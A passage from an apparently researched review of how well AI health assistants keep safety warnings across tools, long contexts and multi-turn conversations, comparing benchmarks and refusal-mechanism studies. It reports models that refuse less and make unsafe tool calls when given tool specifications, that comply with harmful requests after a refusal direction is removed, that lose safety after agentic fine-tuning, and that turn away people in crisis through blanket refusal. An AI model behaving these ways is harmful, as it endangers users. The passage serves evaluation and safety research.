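Adding tools seemed to make the problem appear earlier. In another version of the sessions, Gamage added 20 tool specifications, or roughly 10,000 tokens. Mistral's compliance with the bullet point rule at turn 5 was 50% with the added tools and 73% without them, but by turn 25 it was 20% in both versions.

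Gamage calls a rule against doing something an "omission constraint" and a rule to do something a "commission constraint". These terms are easy to confuse with the ones for errors. A model that leaves out the bleeding warning makes an omission error, but if the developer had told it to include the warning, it would be breaking a commission constraint, the kind Mistral mostly kept following.

So if the study's findings apply to warnings at all, warnings should last. "Always list the danger signs" is a rule to do something, while "Never suggest ibuprofen to anyone on warfarin" is a rule to refrain. If both behaved like Mistral's formatting rules, the model would still list the signs of bleeding late in a long session, but it might also recommend ibuprofen. This failure would resemble the unsafe answers in *TAF-MED* and *MedPRESS*, although those tests don't compare the two kinds of rule.

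I wouldn't put much weight on this prediction. The rules to do something applied to every reply, so the model could copy the status label from its own earlier messages. Gamage favours attention dilution as the explanation for the decline, but says his design can't rule out copying as the reason the rules to do something lasted. A warning about bleeding may be needed only once, so the model would have no earlier warning to copy. Incident reports also naturally include an incident number, even without a rule. When someone asks an ordinary health question, the context often contains no rule about warnings, so the model has to rely on its training.

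### Facts from earlier turns and earlier conversations

Even a model that reliably warns people on warfarin about ibuprofen has to connect a question about ibuprofen with the user's earlier mention of warfarin. *CURATe* (Alberts, Lupu and colleagues, 2024) tests this within a single conversation. In the first message, the user mentions a severe allergy, a phobia, a physical limitation or a past trauma, along with three unimportant facts. The user then asks three trivia questions. In the fifth message, they ask about an activity that is dangerous for them in particular.

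To pass in *CURATe*, an answer has to acknowledge the user's constraint and take it into account. General caution, such as advising someone with a serious lung disease to get fit before climbing Kilimanjaro, isn't enough. This is close to scoring whether the model gives a specific warning, so *CURATe* is more relevant to safety guidance than the refusal studies, even though its ten models are old.

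The trivia questions had little effect on the better models. Several of the larger ones passed between 93.9% and 99.5% of the time when the user was the only person involved, although GPT-3.5 Turbo passed only 27.9% of the time. Other people's wishes had a larger effect. When the conversation also mentioned three people who wanted to do the activity, the average pass rate fell from 75.1% to 43.2%. For example, a user with a peanut allergy was less safe if the conversation mentioned that their partner loved pad thai. Mentioning three people with unrelated preferences had a much smaller effect, so the conflict caused most of the drop, not the extra text.

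The models also still had access to the fact. In the version with two other people, six models passed an average of 47.8% of the time, and this rose to 94.6% when the final message also asked them to consider the user's personal risks. Alberts and colleagues also tried moving the fact to the middle of the conversation, closer to the question that depended on it. Pass rates fell, though they should have risen if distance alone caused the failures.

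*CURATe* doesn't include a version with the fact and the question in the same message, so it can't show exactly how much the intervening turns lower performance. Its judge, Llama 3.1 405B, was also the highest-scoring model. Most importantly, the conversation is five turns long and the fact stays in the context, whereas an assistant with long-term memory may have to retrieve the fact first.

*PReMind* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested that step with much newer models. The assistant sees a picture, perhaps of someone who has fallen, and a request that doesn't mention the danger or the person's name. It can search a memory containing facts about several people, pets and belongings, including lookalikes with different needs. In 140 cases, a good answer has to deal with the visible hazard and use a fact from memory, such as a medical condition. *Joint success* means the answer does both without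 mixing up the people or giving critically harmful advice.

| Model | Joint success when the model must decide to search | Joint success when memory is supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32.4% | 52.9% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 12.9% | 76.4% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 5.0% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 12.9% | 15.7% |

For the two GPT models, most of the failures went away when the researchers supplied the memory. These models could use the facts but often didn't look for them. The small Qwen model barely improved, so its main difficulty was using the facts. In all 140 cases, a search would have returned the right entry among the top four results, so poor search results don't explain the gap. But supplying the memory also turned a two-step exchange into a single answer, and Oh and colleagues note that the comparison doesn't isolate the decision to search.

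The models kept general safety guidance much more reliably than personal guidance. In the main test, where models had to decide whether to search, GPT-6.1-Sol responded adequately to 98.4% of urgent hazards, but its advice reflected the relevant personal fact only 43.0% of the time. For GPT-6-Luna, the figures were 87.8% and 11.2%.

Volunteers who hadn't seen the models' answers judged that the personal fact changed the right course of action in 52 of 56 cases. But the pictures and memories are artificial, no independent clinicians checked the reference answers, and the main judge was GPT-6-Luna, one of the models tested.

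*PReMind* still comes closest to testing the case where the woman mentioned her warfarin last month. The assistant may be able to identify the combination as dangerous and have her warfarin use stored in memory, yet never search for it because a question about a sore knee doesn't seem to require it. But searching memory every time can bring irrelevant personal facts into answers that don't need them.

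### Real conversations

In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) studied real-world use. They collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found 15,555 conversations about health. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored the safety of the answers from 1 to 7, and the researchers treated a score of 3 or less as high-risk. The score combines the likelihood and severity of harm with the adequacy of safeguards, so either bad advice or missing warnings can lower it.

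For 5,657 of these conversations, the user had revealed something relevant to their health in an earlier conversation. The researchers compiled a profile from the earlier conversations and had Gemini score the same answers again, this time with the profile.

| Country | High-risk without profile | High-risk with profile |
|---|---|---|
| India | 29.3% | 44.4% |
| Brazil | 26.1% | 42.7% |
| Nigeria | 38.3% | 51.8% |
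| Pakistan | 36.5% | 51.1% |

About a quarter of the conversations that had seemed acceptable became high-risk. The high-risk share rose most for fitness and lifestyle coaching, by 26 to 30 percentage points. An exercise plan that is fine for most people can be dangerous for someone who has recently had surgery.

Only the judge received the profile, and the answers didn't change, so the comparison measures how much danger a judge misses without the profile. It doesn't show that stored facts made ChatGPT's answers less safe, or that ChatGPT had those facts in its context when it answered. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella argue that the model used information about people to personalise its tone and content without adjusting its safety behaviour. That may be true, but to test it they would need to compare answers that ChatGPT wrote with and without access to the history.

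Some of the rise could also come from the judge. A judge that is given a list of someone's health problems and asked whether the advice is safe for that person may grade more strictly. Giving the judge a different user's profile would show how large this effect is. Random variation alone can't explain the rise, because scores fell about three times as often as they rose.

Longer conversations can also raise these figures because the researchers scored each conversation by its worst answer, which gives a longer conversation more chances to count as high-risk. If 5% of answers were high-risk and independent of one another, 23% of conversations with five answers would be high-risk, and 40% of those with ten. The high-risk share rose from GPT-3.5 through to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, and the researchers suggest longer conversations as one possible reason. Under this scoring rule, longer conversations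 would raise the share even if individual answers were as safe as before. *TAF-MED* also counts conversations with any unsafe answer, which is why its conversation-level rate is 71.6% although no single turn has a rate above 63.0%.

To find out what had gone wrong, one of the researchers read 128 high-risk conversations, which Gemini had scored without the profile. In 61, the advice was incorrect or harmful, but this category combines missing warnings with factual errors, harmful instructions and advice that was unsafe for an infant or another vulnerable person, so warnings could have been missing in far fewer. In 56, ChatGPT went beyond what it could safely handle without referring the user to a professional, or played down how serious or urgent the situation was. The second count is a more useful measure of safety guidance, although the two categories overlap and the researchers call the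 numbers illustrative.

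## Which benchmarks measure retention, and can their scores be compared?

None of the benchmarks in the table below measures how well models retain warnings. Most benchmarks that score safety guidance test it in only one setting. Those that compare settings mostly score something else, such as refusals or multiple-choice answers. The benchmarks' scores can't be compared with one another because each is a percentage of something different.

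Three other benchmarks score health answers. *Introducing HealthBench* presents OpenAI's collection of 5,000 health conversations, built with 262 doctors from 60 countries. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses CPGBench to test whether models follow medical guidelines. *Medical Red Teaming Protocol of Language Models* (Corbeil, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses PatientSafetyBench to rate the harmfulness of answers to patients.

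| Benchmark or study | What changes | What it scores | Same questions in each setting? | Judge | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Nothing | Doctors' criteria, including safety and escalation | One setting | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1, o3 and others |
| CPGBench | Nothing | Whether the next reply follows a guideline | One setting | LLM judge | 8 |
| PatientSafetyBench | Nothing | Harmfulness, from 1 to 5 | One setting | LLM judge | Small models only |
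| PatientAgentBench | Patient and request, always with tools | Clinical safety, including missing cautions | No | Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | 10 |
| Breast cancer study | Search tools and helper agents | Treatment recommendations | Yes | LLM judge | 5 |
| Takehi and colleagues | Image tools | Refusals of harmful requests | Yes | LLM judge | 11 |
| Mind the GAP | Instructions, always with tools | Written refusals and forbidden tool calls | Yes | Fixed rules | 6 |
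| DoseBench | Drug facts and a checklist | Dosing decisions | Yes | Two annotators' labels | 8 |
| SaFE-Scale | Quality and amount of retrieved text | Dangerous multiple-choice answers | Yes | Radiologist's labels | 34 |
| LongSafety | Added documents | Unsafe content | Yes, with a stricter pass rule for long inputs | LLM judge | 16 |
| TAF-MED | Turns | Unsafe guidance | No, each turn asks something new | GPT-4o | 8 |
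| CURATe | Other people's wishes | Whether the answer respects a personal risk | Yes | Llama 3.1 405B | 10 |
| PReMind | Memory searched or supplied | Visible hazard and personal fact | Yes | Mainly GPT-6-Luna | GPT-6.1-Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and others |

DoseBench comes closest to giving a retention figure, but it scores whether a model recognises that information is missing, and its published totals only set an upper limit. CURATe and PReMind come closest to scoring a specific warning, but neither compares an assistant with tools to one without.

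### Scoring the guidance itself

HealthBench uses criteria written by doctors. The criteria cover accuracy, safety, communication, understanding of context, completeness and appropriate escalation, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). GPT-4.1 does the scoring. Its scores agreed with doctors' scores about as well as doctors' scores agree with each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

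HealthBench Professional, a later version built around clinical work, includes a comparison that looks relevant to retention. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, while doctors with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. The article raises the question of how much of the model's 11-point gain comes from the clinical setup and how much from the way OpenAI built the benchmark.

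Even if a gain came entirely from the setup, we couldn't infer from it whether the answers kept their warnings. The score combines many criteria, so an answer could lose the warning about bleeding and still score higher by adding detail. To measure retention, an evaluator would have to compare results on only the criteria that call for a warning or referral. HealthBench would be a good source of such criteria, since it has a category for emergency referrals.

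Newer models have passed the launch scores, but it's hard to say which one leads. LLM Stats' *HealthBench Professional* puts Claude Fable 5 first among four models, with 0.660, while LLM Reference's *HealthBench Professional* puts GPT-5.6 Sol first among three, with 60.5. All four LLM Stats results are self-reported, and LLM Reference ranks models by length-adjusted scores. Neither list reports warnings separately.

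CPGBench is more useful for studying omissions because each test specifies the advice the model should give. Tan and colleagues extracted 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines and generated a conversation for each recommendation, in which a simulated clinician applies it. In the detection task, a model reads the whole conversation and must identify the recommendation. In the adherence task, the conversation stops just before the clinician applies the recommendation, and the model writes the next reply.

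A language model selected 6,632 of the recommendations as safety-critical, meaning that omission, delay or a mistake could lead to severe harm, permanent disability or death within hours or days.

| Model | Safety-critical: detected | Safety-critical: followed | All recommendations: followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.9% | 61.3% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.6% | 48.7% | 50.0% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 78.0% | 47.6% | 49.3% |
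| Qwen3-32B | 90.4% | 44.3% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o | 89.6% | 39.4% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.6% | 32.9% | 37.3% |
| Huatuo-o1-7B | 81.1% | 25.1% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 82.6% | 16.7% | 21.8% |

All eight models detected the safety-critical recommendations more often than the full set of recommendations, but followed them slightly less often. Tan and colleagues interpret the gap between detecting and following as the difference between knowing a guideline and applying it. That probably overstates what the models know, because the detection task includes the recommendation in the conversation, and recognising good advice is easier than thinking of it.

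The gap is still a reason not to test safety guidance with recognition questions. GPT-5 detected fewer safety-critical recommendations than three of the other models but followed the most. Someone choosing a model by its detection score would have picked DeepSeek-R1, which left out or contradicted the recommendation in about half of its replies.

The adherence rates cover recommended treatments and tests as well as cautions, so they don't measure how often models give warnings. They may also be too low, since a model gets only one reply and might sensibly use it to ask a question first. Clinicians judged nearly all the shortened conversations to be a reasonable lead-in to the recommendation, but that doesn't mean the advice had to come in the next message.

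In other cases, the judge was too lenient. When a guideline recommended the cancer drug tebentafusp, GPT-4o mentioned "immunotherapy" in general, and the judge counted this as following the recommendation. A scorer that lenient might accept "be careful with painkillers" as a warning about ibuprofen and warfarin.

The 56 clinicians who checked the benchmark also gave about 55% of its conversations only partial marks for clinical reasonableness. One reason they gave was too little information about the risks of a treatment. An evaluator who reuses these conversations to test warnings would need to fix them first. Otherwise, the model may be continuing a consultation in which the clinician has already left risks out.

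PatientSafetyBench has 466 patient questions written by GPT-4o, such as whether to stop taking insulin when blood sugar is low. An LLM judge scores each answer from 1, a strict refusal, to 5, the most harmful. An answer scored 2 may include warnings and limited help. Corbeil and colleagues count it as safe and treat scores of 3 or higher as violations of their policies.

On this scale, a flat refusal scores better than a careful answer with warnings. The MediPhi medical models averaged about 1.95, compared with 2.2 for Llama 3 8B, but the lower average could reflect more refusals as easily as better guidance. A model that always gives a limited answer with warnings could average 2, and so could one that refuses half the time and breaks the rules the other half. The share of answers at each score would be more informative than the average.

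PatientSafetyBench's policies also make its scores hard to compare with those of *IatroBench*. They require disclaimers about the model's limitations in answers about diagnosis, and they prohibit suggesting dosages. A safe tapering schedule for the alprazolam patient would therefore break the dosage rule. *TAF-MED* probably conflicts with *IatroBench* in the same way.

### Why refusals can't stand in for warnings

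Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) defines a safety evaluation as one that measures whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe that harm would be. The definition explicitly covers risky requests from people who mean no harm, such as a question about the right dose of a drug. Refusing these people may prevent one kind of harm and cause another.

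Suicide and self-harm are the clearest example. A model could do well on a refusal test by refusing every question on the subject, without offering support or directing anyone to human help. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that Anthropic counts turning away a person in crisis as a failure in its own right. Anthropic's tests of long conversations on the subject therefore score whether the response is appropriate. Its *Protecting well-being of users* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 passed 86% of the scenarios and Opus 4.1 passed 56%.

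The Artificial Analysis Safety Index takes the opposite approach. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched the index in December 2026 and explains the scoring in *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, and gives more weight to the refusals. It includes harmless requests because otherwise a model that refused everything would come first.

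This is a reasonable measure for the harms it covers. Artificial Analysis chose harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, and left out subjects where the right response is a matter of judgement. But safety guidance depends on that kind of judgement. In such a test, the woman's question would be a harmless request, and "yes, ibuprofen relieves joint pain" would count as an answer.

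The alprazolam answers showed that refusals and warnings can vary independently, so a tool could change a model's score on this index without changing how often the model warns people, or the reverse.

The index also compares different kinds of system, because it tests proprietary models through the companies' own services and open-weight models without safety classifiers, the separate programs that screen requests or answers. That setup is suited to showing what a motivated attacker could get from each model. A retention test would need to record which part of the system produced the safety message, since a crisis banner and a sentence written by the model can disappear for different reasons.

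### How the test can change the ranking

GPT-5's scores on CPGBench and HealthBench Professional can't be compared directly. It followed 61.3% of the safety-critical recommendations in CPGBench, while its score of 46.2 on HealthBench Professional combines many criteria. Only a change between two settings of the same test can show an effect of tools or context length, and even that change can be misleading.

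One reason scores are hard to compare is that a model with tools doesn't always use them. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* tested six open models on molecules, graphs, music, tables and mathematics, with five wordings of the instructions. It measured accuracy, not warnings or refusals. In one molecule question, Qwen3-8B called the right tool under four wordings and answered correctly each time. Under the fifth, it tried to count the atoms itself and got the answer wrong.

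For each pair of models, the researchers took the difference in accuracy under each wording, then subtracted the smallest difference from the largest. A result of zero would mean that the wording did not affect the gap between the two models. On the molecule questions, the median was 0.17 when models could call tools and 0.02 when the prompt already contained the tools' output. Which model scored higher clearly depended on the wording for four of the 15 pairs when models could call tools, and for none when the prompt contained the output.

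The wording mattered so much because it changed how often some models called a tool. Qwen2.5-72B used its tools in at most 3% of cases when told to give only the answer, but in at least 61% under the other wordings. When the researchers gave three models a second description of the tools, average call rates across the group rose to at least 94%, and the researchers no longer detected any extra sensitivity to wording on the molecule questions.

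Their formula for accuracy applies equally to warnings:

warning rate = *w*₀ + *c* × (*w*₁ − *w*₀)

Here *c* is the share of answers in which the model calls the tool, *w*₁ is the warning rate in those answers, and *w*₀ is the warning rate in answers without a call. Suppose two models both give the bleeding warning in 90% of answers without a call and 60% of answers with one. If the first model calls the interaction checker 80% of the time and the second 20%, their overall warning rates are 66% and 84%. A new tool description that swapped their call rates would reverse their ranking, even if neither model changed how it handles the checker's result.

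A model may call the tool mainly for harder questions, so the difference between *w*₁ and *w*₀ isn't necessarily the effect of calling it. Putting the checker's report directly into the prompt avoids this problem. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* adds another useful control, in which every tool returns "no information". Llama 3.1 8B answered 55% of the table questions correctly when it reasoned without tools, 22% with working tools and 19% with the tools that returned no information. Most of the drop therefore came with the tool setup rather than with what the tools returned.

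In some of these failures, the model kept calling the empty tools until it ran out of permitted calls. Four models did this on 17% to 68% of the table questions. A health assistant that did the same might never give a warning. An evaluator using this control for drug interactions would need to be careful, because a model could take "no information" from an interaction checker to mean that there is no interaction. A tool unrelated to the question, such as a currency converter, would be more neutral.

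Scoring can hide a loss of safety guidance even when the test conditions are sound. The rubric proposed by Jiang and colleagues scores seven areas from 1 to 5, and an answer that omits an essential caution gets 2 for avoiding harm. If that answer got 5 in the other six areas, its average would be almost 4.6. The rubric therefore flags safety-critical errors separately, and high scores in other areas can't cancel the flag. It also gives an answer only 2 for handling uncertainty if it says "please consult a doctor" without addressing what is uncertain.

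High scores, like those of the best assistants in PatientAgentBench, also leave little room to rank the models, and small losses are hard to confirm. Even if the tool answers gained no warnings, they would have to lose at least six for the exact version of McNemar's test to give a p-value below 0.05. Six warnings are 3% of a 200-question test but 15% of a 40-question one, so a small benchmark could easily miss a real decline.

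Rankings can also change during a conversation. In *TAF-MED*, Llama 4 Maverick gave the most unsafe first answers, but Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the most unsafe second and third ones. Ryan reports that Anthropic is similarly concerned that a model may handle the first message well but respond inappropriately by the fifth. A single-turn ranking is therefore a poor guide to choosing an assistant for a long consultation.

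### A sound retention test

A good test would start with ordinary questions that contain every fact needed to see the danger, as the woman's does when she mentions her warfarin. Before seeing any answers, two clinicians would independently list the warnings that any acceptable answer to each medical question must include, along with equivalent ways of giving them. They would drop any warnings they couldn't agree on. Lawyers and financial advisers would do the same for questions in their fields.

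The evaluator would then put each question to the same model in several versions, with identical standing instructions.

| Version | What a lost warning would point to |
|---|---|
| Question only, asked again | Chance |
| Question only, with a word limit | Shorter answers |
| Irrelevant tool available | The presence of a tool |
| Checker's report in the prompt | The content of the report |
| Checker available | The decision to call it, or the process of calling it |
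| Full drug label in the prompt | Retrieved text in general |
| Same label without the caution | Accurate but incomplete text |
| Question after a long medical record | Length, or distraction by the record |
| Question late in a conversation | Earlier turns |

The record and the earlier turns must not contain anything that changes the right answer. Testing several lengths would show whether a loss grows gradually or appears suddenly. The versions with a working checker also need several wordings and at least two tool descriptions, and the evaluator should publish the call rate for each.

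Every version needs repeated runs. With five runs, if the number of answers containing the warning falls from five to one, the warning has almost certainly become less likely, while a fall from three to two could easily be chance. Even with repeated runs, a benchmark needs a large set of questions. Suppose a tool removes the warning from 20% of answers and adds it to 5%, as in the earlier invented example. The usual sample-size formula for McNemar's test gives about 85 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the change. If the tool removes the warning from 10% and adds it to 5%, the formula gives about 470.

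The judge should mark each required warning as present or absent in the text the user sees. This matches Anthropic's advice to split a broad score into separate pass-or-fail items. The judge should record dangerous recommendations separately, so that a warning followed by "a few days should be fine" doesn't count as a success. It shouldn't be told which version produced the answer.

Clinicians should check a sample of the judge's decisions from every version, because a judge that is accurate overall can still show a loss that didn't happen. Suppose a model gives the warning in 80% of its answers both with and without the checker. If the judge detects 95% of the warnings in plain answers but only 85% of those in tool answers, where they may sit in the middle of a summary of the report, the measured rates would be 76% and 68%. The model would seem less careful with the checker only because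 the judge missed more of its warnings.

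## Why might tools and long contexts displace safety guidance?

If a paired test found that the woman with the sore knee gets the bleeding warning less often when the model has an interaction checker, there would be at least five possible reasons. Tool specifications might weaken an internal signal linked to caution, or the model's safety training might not carry over from chat. The model might rely on the text it receives instead of what it learned in training, or the rest of the input might crowd out the facts that call for a warning. Having the checker might also shift the model's role from advising her to reporting what the checker found.

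Nearly all the evidence on these explanations comes from studies of refusals, harmful actions or false information. Applying it to warnings is an inference, and a doubtful one for some of the explanations.

### A weaker refusal signal

A language model turns the text it reads into lists of numbers called activations. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a pattern in these numbers that strongly affects whether a model refuses a request. Removing the pattern made chat models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the same method to investigate why models refuse less often when they have tools.

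They took 400 harmful requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 turn each into a harmless one with the same scenario and tools. Using 70% of the pairs, they averaged the model's activations at the end of the input, once for the harmful requests and once for the harmless ones. The difference between the two averages is the *refusal direction*. To score a new input, they projected its activations onto that direction:

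refusal score = *h* · (*m*₁ − *m*₀) ÷ ‖*m*₁ − *m*₀‖

Here *h* is the new input's activations, *m*₁ is the harmful average and *m*₀ is the harmless average. Suppose activations consisted of only two numbers, with a harmful average of (5, 4) and a harmless average of (2, 0). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the direction is (0.6, 0.8). The harmful average scores 6.2 and the harmless average scores 1.2. If a harmful request has activations of (4, 3) in chat, it scores 4.8, which is closer to the harmful average. If adding tools changes its activations to (3, 1), it scores 2.6, which is closer to the harmless average.

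Pan and colleagues then checked how well the scores separated the remaining harmful and harmless requests. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

| What the model saw | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request in chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
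| Role description added | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.916 |
| Tool-use instructions also added | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| Tool specifications also added | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Same specifications in plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| Standard format, but nonsense words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |
| Chat padded to a similar length | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |

Specifications caused the largest drop in all three models. Pan and colleagues report an average drop of 0.136 from the original chat, but that figure includes the effect of the other additions. The specifications themselves account for 0.099, or about three quarters of it.

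The format of tool specifications seems to matter more than their content. Developers usually write these specifications with brackets and labelled fields. Rewriting them as plain text recovered much of the separation, while replacing the words with nonsense and keeping the format made little difference. Pan and colleagues suggest that training on tool use may have taught models to treat this format as a cue to act.

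The score is best treated as a diagnostic, because part of the drop comes from using a direction learned in chat. Recalculating the direction from Llama's inputs with tools raised separation from 0.740 to 0.834, which recovered about half of the fall from 0.927. The information was still there, but the chat direction captured it less well.

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the behaviour this signal explains. The signal was weaker with tools in four of five models, and a weak signal predicted unsafe tool calls in all five. But restoring it to its level in chat prevented only 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls in four models, mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool. In Gemma 3 27B, it prevented 90%, almost entirely in the same way. The signal did not measurably weaken in Llama 3.1 70B, yet that model made unsafe calls for 23% of the harmful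 requests it had refused in chat.

A competing explanation is that the model still recognises harm but needs a stronger signal before it refuses. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) could still tell harmful from harmless requests from the activations of eight models with tools. At the same measured level of harm, the models refused less often with tools than in chat. Refusals dropped as soon as the relevant tools were visible, even when the prompt told the model to answer in prose. However, the scoring also changed at that point, from an LLM judge to a check for the relevant tool calls, which could account for some of the drop.

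None of these studies measured warnings. Gupta and colleagues counted an answer as compliance if it complied with a harmful request, even if it added a disclaimer. The closest work is *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, in which Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found partly separate directions for different kinds of refusal, some of them associated with professional disclaimers. However, a disclaimer such as "I am not a doctor" doesn't warn the user about a specific danger such as bleeding.

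There is also a more basic problem with applying this explanation to the woman: her question is harmless, so its refusal score should be low with or without tools. In Llama, the standard format moved activations away from refusal at every layer for harmful requests, but towards refusal in the later layers for harmless ones. If the same is true of her question, the explanation gives little reason to expect the warning to be lost.

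Pan and colleagues' remedy, SafeKeep, has the same limitation. It first shows the model the tool specifications in plain text and asks whether the request is unsafe. If the model judges it safe, the request goes ahead with the original specifications. SafeKeep raised the average refusal rate for harmful requests across four models from 23.8% to 70.6%. The same check with specifications in the standard format reached only 45.0%, although GPT-5.4-mini refused more often with the standard format. SafeKeep would presumably judge the woman's question safe and pass it on without restoring a missing warning.

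An evaluator could test the explanation on warnings by describing the interaction checker once in the standard format and once in plain text. If the warning were equally common in both versions but less common than without the checker, the format would not be the cause of the drop.

### Safety training that doesn't carry over

Developers teach much of a model's safety behaviour through conversations in which the model answers a person in prose. They also train models on tool tasks, where success means completing the job. A model could therefore learn to warn people in conversation without learning to do so when it uses tools. If this is the cause, safety training that includes tools should reduce the loss of warnings, and tool training that ignores safety should increase it.

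Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 offers some support. In a small pilot on a simulated computer with a graphical interface, Anthropic found some kinds of misuse that were absent or much rarer in text-only conversations, and concluded that its standard alignment training is probably less effective in such settings. Claude Opus 4.5 gave similar results. The card describes individual cases without giving rates, and the cases involve harmful requests, not missing warnings.

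Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) provide direct evidence on training in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*. They trained five models further on harmless coding tasks, and three of them also on harmless web tasks. Every model then completed harmful tasks more often. On coding tasks, refusal rates fell in all five models, from 19.9% to 3.2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash but only from 40.1% to 37.0% for GPT-4o-mini. On web tasks, the refusal rate fell from 31.8% to 7.9% for Llama 3.1 8B but rose for the other two models.

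Some of the rise in completed harmful tasks probably comes from greater skill, since the models also got better at harmless tasks. That would explain how GLM-4 9B and Qwen2.5 7B refused more harmful web tasks yet completed more of them. The lower refusal rates are better evidence that the training weakened safety behaviour.

Safety training with tools can help, at least with harmful actions. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) trained models to make a plan, check whether it was safe, and then act or refuse. This reduced harmful behaviour by up to 50% and preserved or improved performance on harmless tasks.

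In *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, Li and Zhao (2026) are more sceptical of this approach. They argue that models trained to refuse learn surface patterns instead of intent, and that developers should control actions from outside the model by limiting its permissions. For example, whether a payment is safe depends on what the user has authorised. Their argument is less of a problem for warnings, because they accept that training can teach a model to avoid harm in its own output, and we can tell from the output alone whether an answer tells the woman about bleeding.

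Some safety behaviours may survive later training better than others. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* compares stock refusals such as "Sorry, I cannot help with that" with answers that explain why a particular request is harmful. The researchers trained three models on 9,000 harmless requests and 1,000 harmful ones, varying only the target answers to the harmful ones. They then trained each model on 10,000 ordinary instructions. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers to a separate set of harmful requests.

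| Model | Stock refusals: before later training | Stock refusals: after | Specific answers: before later training | Specific answers: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.3% | 74.8% | 28.8% | 58.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.9% | 86.5% | 10.5% | 70.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.9% | 79.8% | 35.1% | 60.6% |

Models trained on specific answers were safer than those trained on stock refusals both before and after later training, but part of their final advantage came from starting out safer. In Qwen, later training raised the harmful rate by 29.9 points after specific answers and 25.6 points after stock refusals. In Llama, it rose by 25.5 and 38.0 points, which is much clearer evidence that the safety gained from specific answers holds up better through later training.

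The researchers think stock refusals are fragile because they have little connection to the content of the request. In another test, a model learned to reproduce a fixed refusal almost perfectly within about 100 training steps, about as quickly as it learned a fixed sentence on an unrelated subject.

By that reasoning, a warning about ibuprofen and warfarin should last longer than "I am not a doctor", because it depends on what the woman asked. Sharma and colleagues found a low rate of general disclaimers in newer models, which would fit this pattern, but developers may simply have trained models to drop them. The later training in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* used general instructions and, in one additional test, mathematics. It didn't include tool use, and the researchers didn't measure warnings.

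Poor transfer and a weaker refusal signal could be parts of the same explanation. Training might teach a model to act when it sees a tool specification, and the weaker signal might be how that habit appears in its activations. Rodríguez and colleagues could not determine which stage of training produced the difference they found. Comparing versions of the same model saved before and after tool training could help identify the stage. If both versions lost the same number of warnings when given the interaction checker, tool training would not be the cause.

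### Deference to supplied text

A model might also omit the warning because it gives more weight to the supplied text than to what it learned in training. Developers encourage this when they train models to stay faithful to retrieved documents. In the ibuprofen example, the model would base its answer mainly on the label.

This is well supported when the text is false, as with the altered trial reports in MedCounterFact.

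Text that is accurate but incomplete contains nothing false for the model to defer to, so deference would remove the warning only if the model also treated the text as covering everything the woman needs to know. The DoseBench results make this plausible but don't establish it, because the drug facts may instead have made the models more confident.

*Relevance as a Vulnerability* offers evidence that tools might not displace safety guidance. Models answering harmful requests often used knowledge that wasn't on the page, so they might also supply a warning that a label omits.

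If deference is the cause, models should keep the warning when given the full label and drop it more often when the label omits its caution about blood thinners. A long passage about gardening should have no effect. If models dropped the warning equally often in all three cases, that would be strong evidence against this explanation.

### Competition for attention

When a model writes each word, it uses a mechanism called attention to decide how much weight to give each earlier token. Within each part of this mechanism, the weights add up to 1, so every token added to the input competes with those already there. In a simplified case, one important token scores *a* points higher than each of *N* equally unimportant ones. Its weight is then:

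weight = *e*ᵃ ÷ (*e*ᵃ + *N*)

Suppose the important token is "warfarin" and its advantage is 8. It gets about 75% of the attention weight among 1,000 other tokens, but only about 3% among 100,000. These numbers are invented, and a real model combines many sets of attention weights. A model can learn to score important words more highly. Raising the advantage from 8 to 13 would increase the weight to about 82%, even with 100,000 other tokens, so a fact doesn't inevitably lose most of its weight in a long input.

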